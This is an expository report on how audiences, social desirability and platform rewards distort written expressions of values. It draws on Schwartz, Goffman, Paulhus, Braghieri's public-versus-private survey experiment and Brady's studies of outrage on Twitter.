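# Self-presentation, audience effects and social desirability in written expressions of values

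## Values, audiences and the ways writing can mislead

Self-presentation means shaping what one says or shows to influence how others see one. People do this in conversation and job interviews, and also when they write about what matters to them. Researchers and computer models that try to learn a person's values from text are therefore working with a mixture of what the writer cares about and how the writer wants to be seen. Psychologists use the term social desirability for the tendency to give answers or make statements that others approve of.

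An invented case shows the difficulty. Marit works in an insurance office, and the local food bank asks her for money. She posts publicly, under her own name, that generosity holds a town together and that everyone who can give should give. She writes to an old friend that she will probably donate because the whole office is doing it and it would look odd not to. In a note on her phone that she doesn't intend anyone to read, she writes that she would like to be more generous than she is, but that the deposit for a flat comes first this year. She had thought of giving 100 euros, but she then gives 20.

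Marit may not have lied in either text, but a stranger would think her generous after reading only the post and careful with money after reading only the note. A text's expressed values are the values it conveys about its writer, whether or not the writer acts on them. If the post and the note differ because of Marit's expectations about her readers, that difference is an audience effect.

### What a value is

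A value is a general goal that a person treats as important across situations and ranks against other goals. The psychologist Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, uses both halves of that definition to separate values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Someone's opinion of a new tax is an attitude, and it bears on that person's values only indirectly. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values by the goal behind each:

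| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Stimulation | novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | pleasure |
| Achievement | success by society's standards |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | safety and stability |
| Conformity | restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and ideas |
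| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people, and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. He reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the list had missed, but found no further basic value.

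Generosity is not on the list, and which value it expresses depends on who benefits. Helping a friend move house is benevolence, while feeding strangers across town is closer to universalism. Marit's deposit looks like security, and her remark about the office looks like conformity. Schwartz distinguishes benevolence, which gives people an inner reason to cooperate, from conformity, which leads them to cooperate to avoid trouble for themselves, and either motive could explain the twenty euros.

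The most important thing missing from Marit's public post is how she ranks generosity against other goals. She writes there that generosity matters, which nearly anybody would agree with, but she doesn't compare it with anything else. She does that only in her private note, where she ranks it below a competing goal.

Some values are also harder to express than others. Schwartz gives the example that people whose peers are strongly ethnocentric find it hard to express universalism. He adds that where gender stereotypes prevail, others are likely to reward a woman for pursuing benevolence and penalize her for pursuing power.

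### Performing for readers

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Goffman (1956) described social life in terms of theatre. In his account, people perform in front of others and so guide the impression others form of them. He did not think this was always deliberate. Some people calculate their performance, some do so without being fully aware of it, and others express themselves as their group or role requires, without seeking a particular response.

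Goffman argued that people keep an encounter running smoothly by hiding their own wants behind statements of values that everyone present will probably endorse, at least outwardly. ReviseSociology's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (2016), a summary of his book, quotes the stronger claim that a performance tends to display the values a society officially approves of more than the person's behaviour as a whole does. If that is right, public writing about values should lean towards what the surrounding society honours more than conduct does.

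Goffman offered this as a framework and measured nothing. He acknowledged that his material ranged from respectable research to colourful memoirs. Leary and Kowalski (1990), reviewing the psychological work that followed him in *Impression Management*, observe that he also took little interest in what lay behind the performance. They divide the process into two steps. People first become motivated to control an impression, more so when it bears on their goals, when they value the outcome, or when their current image falls short of the one they want. They then construct the impression, and the values of the person they hope to impress are one of five influences on it. Another is their own idea of who they are, so the impression depends on the writer as well as the audience.

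Goffman had face-to-face encounters in mind, but a writer usually cannot see the reader. In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2011) asked Twitter users whom they pictured reading their posts, and received 226 responses from 181 people. Some pictured friends, some pictured fans, and some pictured an ideal reader much like themselves. A few insisted that they wrote for nobody, although all of them had followers. The readers a writer has in mind are called the imagined audience, and Marwick and boyd stress that this audience can differ entirely from the people who read the post. The sample was not representative, and they did not try to count how common each answer was. The answers do show that a list of followers is a poor guide to whom somebody was writing for.

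Marwick and boyd also describe context collapse, which happens when a platform merges audiences that a person would ordinarily keep apart. Offline, Marit can talk about money one way to her manager and another way to her sister, but her post reaches both. Marwick and boyd borrow an older example from the media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz. The Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael spoke in different styles to black and white audiences until television put him before both at once and he had to choose. He kept the style that engaged his black audience, and alienated white viewers. Many of the Twitter users instead kept to topics that would be safe in front of a parent or an employer.

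Marwick and boyd's account of authenticity challenges the whole idea of values behind a text. They hold that authenticity is a social construct, and ask whether a person is more authentic with a book club or with a gym partner. Marit's note may likewise be one more performance, with herself as the audience. This is a stronger objection to treating private writing as sincere and public writing as a pretence than to looking for values in Schwartz's sense, which by definition persist across situations. A reader can look for what the post, the message, the note and the donation have in common without assuming that any of them shows the real Marit.

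### Fooling others and fooling oneself

Writers can also believe their own flattering accounts of themselves. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), Paulhus analysed the questionnaires psychologists then used to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Among 511 undergraduates, he found that the questionnaires fell into two main groups, which he interpreted as measuring self-deception and impression management.

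Impression management is aimed at other people, and the person doing it is at least partly aware of it. The other component is a flattering view of oneself that the person believes. Paulhus later named a scale for it "self-deceptive enhancement". His questionnaires detect such tendencies with claims too good to be likely, such as "I never cover up my mistakes" (quoted in Lönnqvist, 2008, *Issues in socially desirable responding and personality research*). Researchers still disagree about whether high scorers are biased or really are better behaved.

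In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus compared answers given anonymously with answers given publicly. The scales most closely tied to impression management showed the largest average rise in public. Lönnqvist cites later work with the same pattern, in which impression-management scores changed markedly with the pressure to look good while self-deceptive enhancement scores stayed fairly steady.

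Self-deception limits what anybody can learn by comparing public and private writing. If Marit exaggerates her generosity to impress her colleagues, the exaggeration should shrink in a private note on her phone. But if she sincerely believes she is more generous than she is, she will write the same thing in both places.

Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, include self-deception under self-presentation, while Leary and Kowalski use the term only for impressions made on other people. The narrower use is clearer here, since only impressions made on others depend on who is reading.

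### Three departures from what one holds

If Marit privately thought food banks were a waste of money but praised this one to please her manager, a model given her post would wrongly classify her view of food banks as positive.

Marit could also overstate or understate a value she does hold. She might write "Generosity holds a town together" when she only thinks "I suppose one ought to give something." Among friends who mock do-gooders, she might instead play her concern down. In both cases, the model correctly identifies the value but not how strongly she holds it.

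She could also choose what to mention, which is probably the most common departure. An EBSCO reference article on self-presentation describes most of it as the selective display of true attributes, because people who get caught faking face social penalties. Suppose that over a year Marit writes ten posts that touch on her values, six about helping others, four about independence and none about money. A model that ranks values by how often she mentions them will put security last, though she puts it first in her note. Checking the posts for false or inflated sentences would not help, since there may be none. Because values are ranked against each other, leaving one out also raises the apparent standing of the rest.

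### Level and rank order

An error in measured values can affect the level, which is how high people score on average, or the rank order, which is who scores higher than whom. Suppose four people have private benevolence scores of 2, 3, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and each scores one point higher in public. The average is then too high, at 4.75 instead of 3.75, but the rank order is unchanged.

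Researchers commonly check one set of scores against another with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely the two move together. In this example it is exactly 1. A correlation uses only each person's distance from the group's average, and adding the same amount *c* to every score moves the average by *c* as well:

(*x* + *c*) − (mean + *c*) = *x* − mean

If everyone overstates their kindness by the same amount in public, the correlation between public and private scores doesn't change. Marit, for example, is a quarter of a point above average in both. The correlation would also stay the same if everyone overstated by the same proportion, say a fifth, because the calculation divides out the spread of the scores. A study can therefore find a perfect correlation between public posts and private answers even when the posts make everyone look kinder than they are.

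Whether bias in people's answers matters depends on the purpose of the study. Paulhus and Vazire note that survey researchers would worry about a bias that everyone shared equally, because they want to measure the average. Personality researchers worry more that some people shade their answers further than others. This can change how people rank relative to one another and, as Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) point out, make a questionnaire's predictions less accurate.

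With values, public scores can also misrepresent the order of a person's own priorities. Suppose Marit privately scores 4 on benevolence and 4.5 on security, and only benevolence scores rise by a point in public. Her rank among the four people doesn't change, but benevolence now ranks above security, the reverse of her private order.

### What to check a text against

To say that a text misleads, one needs a benchmark, meaning evidence against which to check a text-based estimate. Researchers use four kinds, each with a main weakness:

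- Private statements, such as diaries or anonymous answers, take away most of the outside audience but leave self-deception where it was.
- Questionnaires put the same questions to everyone, but respondents know they are describing themselves and can flatter themselves on purpose or in good faith.
- Reports by friends come from people with less stake in the flattering version, but friends cannot see thoughts and motives.
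- Behaviour is harder to talk up than an opinion, but a single act can have many motives.

Paulhus and Vazire conclude that no absolute criterion exists for personality, and that researchers have to build confidence from several imperfect measures that agree. These measures agree only moderately. For established measures of the Big Five personality traits, they give correlations of about 0.40 to 0.60 between people's own ratings and the pooled ratings of others who know them well, and they describe the link between self-reports and behaviour as modest. For values, however, they think self-report is the best method available, which leaves a researcher checking one thing Marit wrote about herself against another. Even her donation is an imperfect check, because giving 20 euros where the office can see it is partly a performance too.

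### What a model would need to know

These cases all raise the question of what information a model would need to recover a writer's values from a text. Suppose a model scores the benevolence in Marit's post at 5. She may hold the value at 4 and have added a point for her colleagues. The same words could have come from a writer who holds it at 5 and added nothing, or from one who holds it at 2 and added 3.

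To tell them apart, the model would need to estimate who the writer expected to read the text, what those readers approve of, and how far this writer shifts towards it. It would also need to judge what the writer had left out. This is harder, because a value missing from the page may be unimportant to the writer or just awkward to mention in front of those readers.

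## A campus experiment on public and private opinions

Goffman thought that public performances lean towards the values a society honours, but he never measured how far. Economists have studied the related habit of expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference, which Timur Kuran named preference falsification. If enough people do this, as Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* explains, a policy can seem to have broad support while most people privately oppose it. Marit's post about generosity would hardly count as preference falsification, because she does want to be more generous. Morales and Samahita distinguish expressing a different view from expressing none, a distinction discussed in the next section.

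Econlib also describes a Northwestern University team that interviewed 1,452 students in confidence to find out how common the habit is. Such interviews work only if people notice the habit in themselves and will admit to it. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) instead asked students for their opinions, promised anonymity to only some of them, and compared the answers.

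### The same questions with and without an audience

Braghieri ran the survey three times at two University of California campuses, with 320 students at Santa Barbara in November 2019, 551 there in May 2022 and 828 at San Diego in May 2023. The three samples total 1,699 students.

The students first had to say how much of a $100 prize they would share with a named charity if they won. One participant would receive the prize. In 2023 the charity was Athlete Ally, which campaigns for the inclusion of transgender women in women's sports. In the earlier waves it was the American Association of University Women, whose work includes helping women who have experienced sexual harassment at university get legal support.

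A computer then randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. Students in the private group read that about 200 fellow students would see only combined results, and that nobody, including the researchers, would connect individual answers to a person. Students in the public group read that those 200 students would see individual answers, and that they need not enter their names because the laboratory's recruitment system already had them. Braghieri strengthened this hint that answers could be linked to names in the San Diego wave, which he registered in advance as *PC 3* (2023), by showing students in the public group their own first and last names on the screen.

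Nobody explicitly told students in the public group that their names would be shared with their answers, and in the 2019 wave Braghieri removed the names before passing the answers on. He varied how much students worried about exposure, and some in the public group may not have worried at all.

Both groups then rated their agreement with fifteen statements from 0 to 10. Ten were on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery, and five were on less sensitive subjects such as whether to abolish the one-cent coin. Braghieri had surveyed other students to learn which answer to each statement was more socially acceptable on campus, and he reversed some of the scales so that a higher score always meant a more acceptable answer.

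Each student answered in only one group, so the comparison gives the average audience effect but not the effect on any particular student. Researchers also cannot correlate students' public answers with their private ones.

### A small average shift

Students in the public group gave more acceptable answers to all eight sensitive statements that appeared in every wave. The table, from Braghieri's online appendix, gives the size of each shift and the private averages in the 2023 wave, separately for students who identified as Democrats and those who identified as Independents or Republicans.

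| Statement | Private average, Democrats | Private average, Independents and Republicans | Shift in public towards the acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Confederate statues | 7.59 | 5.44 | 0.25 |
| Require professors to use preferred pronouns | 8.31 | 6.00 | 0.18 |
| Require trigger warnings in class | 6.80 | 5.37 | 0.21 |
| Make sexual harassment training mandatory | 8.81 | 7.68 | 0.16 |
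| Deport people who immigrated illegally (acceptable answer: disagree) | 2.28 | 4.50 | 0.11 |
| Pay reparations for slavery | 6.94 | 4.93 | 0.23 |
| Racial microaggressions are an important campus problem | 6.86 | 5.35 | 0.33 |
| Allow blackface at Halloween (acceptable answer: disagree) | 0.75 | 2.46 | 0.23 |

The shifts average about 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, roughly an eighth of the gap between Democrats' private answers and everyone else's. Combined into one index, they come to about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the private answers spread). If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a student from the middle of the private group to above about 55% of it.

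The evidence for the shift is moderate. When any one statement is left out, the estimate stays between 0.12 and 0.14, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.07, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. After Braghieri corrects for testing eight statements, none of them gives clear evidence by itself. The neutral statements show essentially no shift.

Braghieri's working paper (2021), which has the same title, reported a larger shift of 0.24 standard deviations, or about half a point. The published figure is more reliable because the earlier estimate was imprecise, based only on the 320 students in the 2019 wave. Adding the later waves reduced it by nearly half.

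Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats did. The acceptable answer on these campuses was always the one closer to the Democrats' private average, so the students who shifted most were those who privately disagreed most with the campus norm. In the 2019 wave, students who called themselves moderate or conservative showed the same pattern. The private gap between them and the liberals was one and a half times the public gap, so the public answers made the campus look more uniform than it was.

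Democrats might have shifted less only because their answers were already near the top of the scale and had little room to move. If so, the difference between the parties should have been largest on the statements where most Democrats chose the extreme answer, but Braghieri found that it tended to be slightly smaller there. The difference still doesn't show that conservatives care more about their image, because students whose honest answers already please the audience have little reason to change them, even if they care a lot about how they look.

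### What students wrote in their own words

In 2019 the survey also asked students to write an answer to a question about a named controversial speaker: would it be acceptable for students to disrupt the speaker's talk and prevent it from going ahead? Two readers who did not know which group each answer came from sorted the answers by whether the student accepted the disruption, and they agreed 86% of the time.

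About 30% of the private group found disruption acceptable, and being in the public group raised that figure by around 10 percentage points. The groups also gave different reasons. Braghieri used a simple text classifier to find the three-word phrases that best separated them. The phrase that most strongly indicated a private answer was "freedom of speech", and an answer containing it was five times as likely to come from the private group as from the public one. "Right to say" was also more common in private answers, while "perfectly acceptable to" was more common in public ones.

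These written answers are the closest the study comes to people expressing values. A student who defends a speaker by appealing to free speech names a principle that applies beyond one talk. Fewer students in the public group mentioned free speech, but students were assigned to groups at random, and nothing suggests that this group cared about it less. A model given only the public answers would therefore have ranked free speech too low for this group.

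The factor of five is probably too high. The classifier picks out the most lopsided phrases from many, and in a few hundred short answers those phrases will usually look more lopsided than they would in a fresh sample. The change in the share who accepted disruption doesn't have this problem, but it also comes only from the first wave, because the 2023 questionnaire had no written question.

### Why a speaker exaggerates

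To work out what a reader can still learn from public answers, Braghieri built a signalling model. In such a model, a speaker chooses what to say knowing that listeners will draw conclusions from it, and the listeners draw their conclusions knowing that the speaker chose. Consider a student rating the statement that transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's sports. The student's payoff is

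*u* = *ς* × *s* × *r* × E(*π* | *x*) − *c*(*x*, *π*)

where

- *π* is the student's private position and *x* is the position the student states;
- *ς* (sigma) is how much this student cares about the impression made, which is this student's sensitivity to the audience;
- *s* is how touchy the topic is, from 0 to 1;
- *r* is the share of the audience that will learn of the statement, from 0 to 1;
- E(*π* | *x*) is the audience's average estimate of the private position after hearing the statement;
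- *c*(*x*, *π*) is the cost of misreporting, which is zero for the truth and grows with the distance from it.

The part before the minus sign is esteem. Braghieri assumes the audience thinks better of people it believes hold higher positions. The subtracted part is psychological, such as a dislike of lying.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that listeners take statements at face value, so that adding a point to one's answer raises their estimate by a point. For a student with *ς* = 1, on a topic with *s* = 0.8 that everybody will hear about, the extra point is worth 0.8. If exaggerating by one point has a disutility of 0.6, the student exaggerates. Exaggerating by two points would bring 1.6, but if its disutility is 1.5, the net gain is 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the student stops at one. If only half the audience will hear, the extra point brings 0.4 and the student tells the truth. A less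 image-conscious student with *ς* = 0.5 tells the truth even when everybody is listening.

Braghieri proves that this pattern holds generally within the model. If the topic is mild enough or the audience small enough, everyone is honest. Past a threshold, some people misreport their views, always in the direction the audience approves of.

If listeners know that everybody overstates their support by a point, they will subtract a point. An honest student then seems a point less supportive than they are, and has to exaggerate to be understood correctly. Braghieri notes that letters of recommendation work the same way. Readers expect praise, so a mildly positive letter can harm the candidate.

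### When a reader can undo the exaggeration

Suppose that students' private positions are 2, 4 or 6, each equally likely, and that everyone adds 2 when answering in public. The public answers are then 4, 6 and 8. All of them are false, but a reader who knows that everyone adds 2 can subtract it and recover each private position.

Now suppose that half of the students at each position add 2 and the other half add nothing.

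| Public answer | How often it occurs | What the private position could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 in 6 | 2 or 4, equally likely |
| 6 | 2 in 6 | 4 or 6, equally likely |
| 8 | 1 in 6 | 6 |

A public answer of 4 may come from an honest student whose private opinion is 4 or from an exaggerating student whose private opinion is 2. Even a reader who knows that exactly half of all students exaggerate can't tell from the answer whether this student does.

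Mutual information puts a number on the loss. It measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Before a student says anything, the reader faces three equally likely positions, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. After a public 2 or 8 no uncertainty remains. After a public 4 or 6, which together make up two thirds of the answers, a coin toss remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore two thirds of a bit:

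information in the answer = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

When everyone adds 2, an answer carries the full 1.58 bits. When only half do, it carries 0.92, a loss of 42%.

The mixed group's answers lose information even though they are less exaggerated on average. They average 1 point too high, compared with 2 points when everybody exaggerates. The size of an average shift is therefore a poor guide to how much information is lost. Subtracting 1 from every answer in the mixed group corrects the group's average but puts every student's position off by exactly one point.

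Braghieri proves a general version of this. If people's sensitivity to their audience varies across the whole range from indifference upwards, any misreporting destroys some information. If everyone is equally sensitive, a reader may still be able to recover all the information, provided the scale has room at the top for inflated answers.

He calls the loss of information in the example "scrambling", because honest and exaggerated answers get mixed up. Scrambling can reverse the order of two people. If the exaggerating students added 3 instead of 2, a student at 2 would say 5 and appear more supportive than an honest student at 4. Information can also be lost through pooling, when people with different views all give the same approved answer. If everyone with a private position of 4 or more says 10, a reader can't tell a 4 from a 6, but pooling never puts a less supportive person above a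 more supportive one.

An older model, in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), imagines a social scientist who advises on affirmative action and fears being thought racist. If she is worried enough, she recommends the policy whatever she believes. Listeners who know this learn nothing from her recommendation, even if it is sincere. Morris adds that caring about the public good doesn't necessarily make her honest, since an adviser who expects to be consulted again has reason to protect her reputation.

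Braghieri shows that misreporting can make public answers more informative than honest ones. People may use a scale differently, so that one student's 6 means the same as another's 8, and misreporting can happen to cancel some of that confusion. This requires a fairly special combination of who misunderstands the scale and who exaggerates, but it means we cannot tell from theory alone whether an audience makes answers less informative.

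### How much less the public answers revealed

Measuring the loss directly would require knowing each student's true opinion, which even the private answers may not show. Braghieri instead tested how well the answers predicted things that should be related to that opinion, such as the student's political identity and decisions involving money or a signature. He proves that if statements reveal less about opinions, they must also reveal less about anything related to those opinions. The proof assumes that, among people with the same opinion, the related thing doesn't depend on how image-conscious they are. This seems reasonable for an anonymous donation and a little less certain for a self-chosen political label.

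In the published study, public answers were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones, measured by mutual information, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Bocconi University, where Braghieri works. The working paper put the loss at 25 to 50%. In that paper, Braghieri used the sensitive answers to predict whether students were liberal. He used the answer about harassment training to predict how much they gave to the women's association and whether they signed an anonymous petition for such training two weeks later.

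The appendix reports how well a statistical classifier could identify Democrats from students' answers. Given one student who is a Democrat and one who isn't, it would tell them apart correctly 82% of the time using private answers from the 2023 wave and 75% of the time using public answers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Braghieri also used the answer about transgender athletes to identify students who had given money to Athlete Ally, and the figure fell from 83% with private answers to 73% with public ones. He fitted and tested each classifier on the same students, so all four numbers are probably a little high, but this should affect the private and public groups about equally.

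Braghieri fitted the classifier for the public group on public answers. If all students had inflated their answers in the same way, the fitting would have corrected for the inflation and the predictions would have been just as good. The predictions were worse even after that correction, which is the most important result here for anyone who wants to infer people's views from public text. Training on more public statements of the same kind would not recover the missing information.

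A shift of a fifth of a point can accompany a loss of a third or more because, as the worked example shows, most students may barely change their answers while a minority change theirs a lot. The average then stays nearly the same, but each answer becomes harder to interpret. Braghieri split the loss from the 2019 wave into its two sources and found that most of it came from scrambling. He could also reproduce the public answers closely by adding suitable noise to the private ones. The split assumes that private answers are honest, though the rest of the analysis doesn't.

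Students in the public group might also have been distracted or uneasy and answered less carefully. That should have made their answers to the neutral statements less predictive of party too, but there was no detectable decline. Using those answers, the classifier ranked pairs correctly 57% of the time in private and 60% in public, a difference well within chance. However, the neutral answers predicted party so weakly even in private that a decline would have been hard to detect.

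Braghieri's original plan for the 2019 data did not include the mutual-information analysis. Before the 2023 wave, he registered the existing paper as his plan, so there is less reason to suspect that he chose the measure for that wave after seeing the answers.

### What fellow students could tell

Braghieri trained his classifiers on the answers of hundreds of students. Ordinary readers have only their own sense of how people exaggerate, and he tested how accurate that sense is.

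In May 2020, students at Santa Barbara saw the public answers from the 2019 wave and guessed what the private average had been. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus. On a typical sensitive statement, 74% guessed correctly which way the public answers differed from the private ones. Students made larger corrections for the sensitive statements than for the neutral ones, and their typical guesses came close to the private averages. Those with high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, did best.

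Before they started, these students had seen the public and private answers to two of the statements as examples. Braghieri repeated the exercise without the examples in late 2023, with 656 students at San Diego. This time the students overestimated how much their peers had distorted their answers.

The instructions in both versions drew attention to the difference between public and private answers, which rarely happens in everyday reading. So in 2023 Braghieri also tested whether students would think of it unprompted. Some guessers first read only the private group's instructions, and others read only the public group's. Each then estimated what percentage of Democrats, and of Independents and Republicans, had agreed that people who immigrated illegally should be deported. If guessers allowed for social image without being reminded, the two groups' estimates should have differed. According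 to Orlando, students tended to take public statements as authentic when nobody had mentioned social image, so they discounted those statements too little. Students who were prompted but given no examples discounted them too much.

Students were much worse at telling who had shifted. In the 2020 version, 46% correctly said that liberals had shifted less than moderates and conservatives, but 36% thought the reverse. About 70% believed that white students had shifted more than others, and the most common answer about gender was that men had shifted more than women. The 2019 data supported neither belief. More than 60% of the students who guessed also overestimated how many of these questions they had got right.

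Braghieri found that such errors led students to read too much into public opinions. They greatly overestimated how well public support for reparations indicated that a student was liberal. Public support would still have been a fairly good sign of a liberal if liberals and conservatives had adjusted their answers equally in public. But conservatives had adjusted theirs more, so their public answers had moved closer to the liberals'.

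Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, found a similar weakness with different material. They paid people to predict what others would choose, after showing them either real choices with something at stake or claims about what the others would choose. The claims leaned towards the virtuous option. Predictors were reasonably sceptical of the claims overall, but did not adjust their scepticism for the direction or size of the bias. People seem to know that others exaggerate, but to be poor at judging which statements to discount and by how much.

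### From campus opinions to values

Both universities are in California and lean liberal. The college-ranking company Niche placed Santa Barbara in the 16th percentile of colleges ordered from most to least liberal. On a conservative campus, the pressure might be toward conservative views instead, and Braghieri's data don't show whether it would be as strong.

The audience was also unusually weak, since students in the public group had reason to suspect only that some strangers at the same university might see their names beside a set of numbers. Marit's post certainly reaches her manager, and she has to work with him afterwards. Students in the private group still knew that researchers would read their answers, and any self-deception affected both groups' answers. For all these reasons, the gap between what people privately think and what they post under their own names could be larger than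 the one Braghieri measured.

The experiment's main limitation for this report is that he measured attitudes to policies rather than values. Golman (2021), in *Acceptable Discourse*, discusses a person who opposes affirmative action because they believe it will create inequity. That person may share a supporter's values and disagree only about the policy's effects, yet an audience may attribute their opposition to prejudice. If they pretend to support the policy, they misrepresent their attitude but might give a truer impression of their values than open opposition would.

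People could also misreport their values in a different way. Hardly anybody loses esteem by saying that fairness or kindness matters, so people have less to gain from lying about whether they hold a value than from adjusting how highly they rank it. The model applies to such rankings, since it needs only an audience with preferences, a reason not to misreport, and people who differ in how much they care. However, the 30 to 50% figure is specific to these students, statements and audience.

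Most of the evidence also consists of numbers on a scale. Every student had to answer every question, while someone writing a post chooses the subject and can avoid awkward ones. Schulz (2024), in *What Would You Say?*, studied something closer to actual language by asking people which political catchphrases they would use in randomly varied social settings. The settings were hypothetical, though, and respondents reported what they thought they would say.

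## What social platforms reward and what users leave unsaid

Braghieri's students received no likes or shares for their answers. On social platforms, users reward some posts this way, which can change how strongly people express a moral view. People can also post nothing, and their silence changes which views appear.

### How likes teach outrage

Much of the evidence on rewards concerns moral outrage, the mixture of anger and disgust people feel when they think somebody has broken a moral rule. Outrage is an emotion, but readers infer values from it. If Marit writes furiously about a landlord who evicted a family in December, her readers will conclude that she cares a lot about strangers' welfare. But if she learned to write this way from the likes on her earlier posts, they will overestimate how much she cares.

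Angry moral language gets rewarded. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Brady and others found that each word in a tweet that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) then asked whether such rewards teach people to express more outrage.

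The researchers first had to identify outrage in millions of tweets. They counted a tweet as outraged if its author seemed to be responding to a violation of their own morals, felt emotions such as anger or contempt, and blamed somebody or wanted them punished. Annotators applied this definition to 26,000 tweets about five American controversies, including the Senate hearings on the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. A classifier trained on these labels matched them 75% of the time. Because about 44% of the tweets were labelled as outraged, labelling every tweet "not outraged" would have been right about 56% of the time. The classifier is therefore useful for spotting trends across many tweets but unreliable for any single one.

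The researchers then collected the tweet histories of 7,331 people, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half had tweeted about Kavanaugh, and the other half, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about United Airlines. For each day, the researchers compared how much outrage a person expressed with how many likes and shares that person's outraged tweets had received the day before. They controlled for the person's number of followers, how much they tweeted, their outrage over the past week, and the response to their other tweets.

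When the response to outraged tweets doubled, people expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. If the doubled response lasted, somebody who writes one outraged tweet a day would write one extra every five to seven weeks. Brady and colleagues call the effect small but argue that it can build up over time and across a network, though they did not measure this. They found a weaker effect among people who had been tweeting for longer, and suggest that these people had already done most of their learning.

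Outrage also rises for many reasons other than likes. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, followed Twitter through the 2020 American election year and traced every major shift in political hostility to events offline. Those events drew in people who had not been particularly prone to hostility before. Brady and colleagues still found a link between likes and later outrage after allowing for unusual days, but they acknowledge that tweet histories cannot establish that likes caused the outrage.

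Users also seem to be influenced by what others in their network write. Those with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after Brady and colleagues allowed for each user's own ideology. These users also responded less to likes. The researchers suggest that people who can see how others write in their feed have less to learn from likes. But angry people may choose extreme networks in the first place, and the researchers had to use the network's ideology as a stand-in for its outrage because they could not analyse the tweets of more than 27 million friends and followers.

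### Choosing tweets for likes

Two experiments, with 120 participants each, tested for causation. In the first, the participants, all liberals, scrolled through twelve tweets from a network they had supposedly just joined. One group saw nine outraged tweets and three neutral ones, and the other saw only neutral ones. Each participant then chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet thirty times, earning likes for each choice and a possible bonus based on their total likes. Outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups.

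On the first choice, before anybody had received a like, people who had seen the outraged feed were about five times as likely to pick the outraged tweet as the neutral one, while people who had seen the neutral feed were 1.7 times as likely to pick the neutral one. As the likes came in, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% a round in the neutral-feed group and 4% in the outraged-feed group, which had started near the maximum.

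In the second experiment, people with the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those. Likes can therefore encourage restraint as readily as anger, depending on which one people in the network reward.

These experiments show that people quickly learn what a network rewards and will go along with it when they have a reason to. They don't show that anyone became angrier, and participants chose among ready-made tweets instead of writing their own. In the first experiment, every tweet took a liberal position, so no liberal had to speak against their own side to win likes. The rewards changed how strongly people expressed a position they probably already held. A model that treats outrage as a measure of how much somebody cares would identify their position correctly but be wrong about how strongly they hold it.

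### What authors felt and what readers saw

In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used the classifier to find political tweets as people posted them. The researchers messaged the writers within fifteen minutes to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets without knowing who had written them and rated the writers' feelings on the same seven-point scale.

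The first round had 133 authors and 110 readers, the second had 200 authors and 190 readers, and in the third, 350 new readers judged the second round's tweets. In each round, readers rated the authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the authors had, but they did not overestimate happiness. Readers' outrage ratings still rose and fell with the authors' own, so they could partly tell angrier authors from calmer ones.

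This gap could arise because authors write more angrily than they feel, or because readers see anger that isn't there. The evidence points more towards the readers. Those who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more (a correlation of about 0.2), while the authors' history of likes did not predict the gap, as one would expect if authors had learned from likes to exaggerate. However, Brady and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations. The authors' ratings are also an imperfect benchmark, because some authors may have cooled down before answering or may not have wanted to seem furious to university researchers.

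Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data for the Institute for Replication and found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the three rounds with real tweets. The reported effects remained after he corrected the error, so it does not explain them, but a new sample of tweet authors would be a stronger test.

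*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* reports that the same people felt about a fifth of a standard deviation more outrage when they had been using Twitter, so it would also be wrong to conclude that online outrage is mostly for show.

Brady and colleagues also arranged tweets into two mock feeds. The people who wrote the tweets had reported equal outrage in both, but readers had greatly overestimated the outrage in one feed's tweets. People who saw that feed rated the network's outrage at 5.82 out of 7, against 3.53 for the other feed. Much of this difference arose because the researchers had chosen that feed's tweets for looking angrier than they were. A more informative comparison is with the average of 5.30 that readers gave the same tweets when judging them one at a time. People judged the group to be angrier than its individual messages suggested. In a further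 experiment, people who had seen the angrier-looking feed also considered outrage more appropriate in the network. Overestimating other people's anger may therefore lead readers to express more of their own.

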